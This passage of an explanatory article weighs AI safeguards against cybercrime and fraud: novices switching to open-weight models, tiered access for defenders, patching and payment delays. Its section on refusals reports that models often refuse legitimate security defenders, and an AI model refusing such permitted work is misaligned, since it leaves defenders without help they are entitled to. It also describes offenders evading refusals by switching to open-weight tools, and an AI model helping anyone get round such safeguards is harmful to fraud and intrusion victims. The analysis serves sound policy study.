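Most casual novices would probably not switch to open-weight models if safeguards blocked them. The best precedent is the booter vDOS, which sold denial-of-service attacks. When it had trouble taking payments, only 11 percent of the affected customers switched to Bitcoin. Forum users who tried open-weight models also complained about slow performance and expensive hardware. But vDOS's customers wanted to knock opponents out of video games, and a novice who expects to steal thousands of dollars has more reason to switch.

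Novices may not have to switch models themselves, because a skilled seller can build an open-weight model into a phishing kit or criminal chatbot and offer it to hundreds of customers. In the filter example, the safeguard stops 720 novices but lets 80 skilled offenders through. If one of those 80 sold a working product to all 720 novices, the safeguard would have kept out almost nobody. Developers therefore have good reason to concentrate on people who build tools for others, even if those people commit few offences themselves.

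### Do refusals hurt defenders more than attackers?

The researchers who analysed the 14 break-ins argue against making models refuse more often. According to Help Net Security's summary, they think more refusals would hurt defenders more than attackers, who can turn to older or less restrictive models. Defenders can't switch as freely because they usually work for organisations that have to follow a supplier's rules.

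There is good evidence that refusals hinder defenders. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Even vetted researchers complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, which completed 57.3 percent of the advanced requests in OpenAI's test. One security company that tried its successor told OpenAI that the new model took less than a day on problems that earlier models had failed to solve over weeks. OpenAI chose that testimonial, but it gives some idea of what a defender without access might lose.

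Tiered access helps large security companies most. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show Anthropic that it has been registered for at least a year, employs at least two certified testers and has done recent work. Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower. Even the two-day target for Defense Access is too long for a hospital that has never applied and discovers an intruder in its network on a Saturday night. Anthropic is also more cautious about companies that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, so a firm that analyses malware for the police may find it harder to get access.

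The main reply to the objection that refused users can turn to another model is that the least committed people would not look for one. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging evidence that safeguards were having "real effects" in limiting new kinds of AI-assisted harm on the forums they studied. Volunteers who were refused in RAND's trial could safely keep asking, whereas a nervous first-time offender might take a refusal as a sign that someone was watching. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that developers avoid enabling new attackers while continuing to develop advanced cyber abilities, which is close to the aim of tiered access.

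Which side is right depends on how many people switch to other tools. If nobody switches, the safeguard in the filter example prevents 48 percent of the harm, so removing it would reduce harm overall only if better-equipped defenders could prevent more than that. If half of the stopped novices and 90 percent of the stopped skilled offenders switch, that threshold falls to 20 percent. The objection is therefore strongest for abilities that open-weight models already have, because a refusal then slows defenders but barely hinders a determined attacker, and weakest for the newest abilities, which attackers can't yet get elsewhere.

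### Measures that work whatever the tool

Fixing a software flaw protects against every intruder who would have exploited it, whether they used a hosted model, an open-weight model or no model. Shortening the wait between publishing a fix and delivering it to users matters more now that models can work backwards from the fix to the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM 5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, while the fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

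Access limits and patching work best together. OpenAI used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find a serious flaw in Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed it. If vetted defenders get an ability six months before everyone else, they can use it to look for flaws before attackers can. But this head start does not protect computers whose owners don't install the updates, so Aguirre and colleagues also advise companies to keep patching known flaws and to prepare for more persistent attackers.

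Payment delays work similarly against fraud. If a bank holds the first payment to an unfamiliar account for a day, the victim has time to ask a relative about it and the bank has time to check the recipient. The delay works just as well when a person wrote the fraudulent messages, and a fraudster can't avoid it by changing models. If it prevented 40 percent of the harm from both novices and skilled offenders, it would prevent twice as much harm as the safeguard in the example where half of the stopped novices switch. Together, the two would prevent 52 percent.

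Delays also hold up legitimate payments, most of which are urgent to somebody. They don't help a romance fraud victim who still believes the story a day later, or one who pays in cryptocurrency without going through a bank that day. Patching doesn't stop an intruder who logs in with a stolen password.

Delaying payments or fixing software flaws would not have helped the women whose photographs Grok altered, because the harm was done once the pictures appeared. For that offence, a refusal by the model is much more useful. Even if determined users can find another tool, it stops the many people who joined in only because it was easy.
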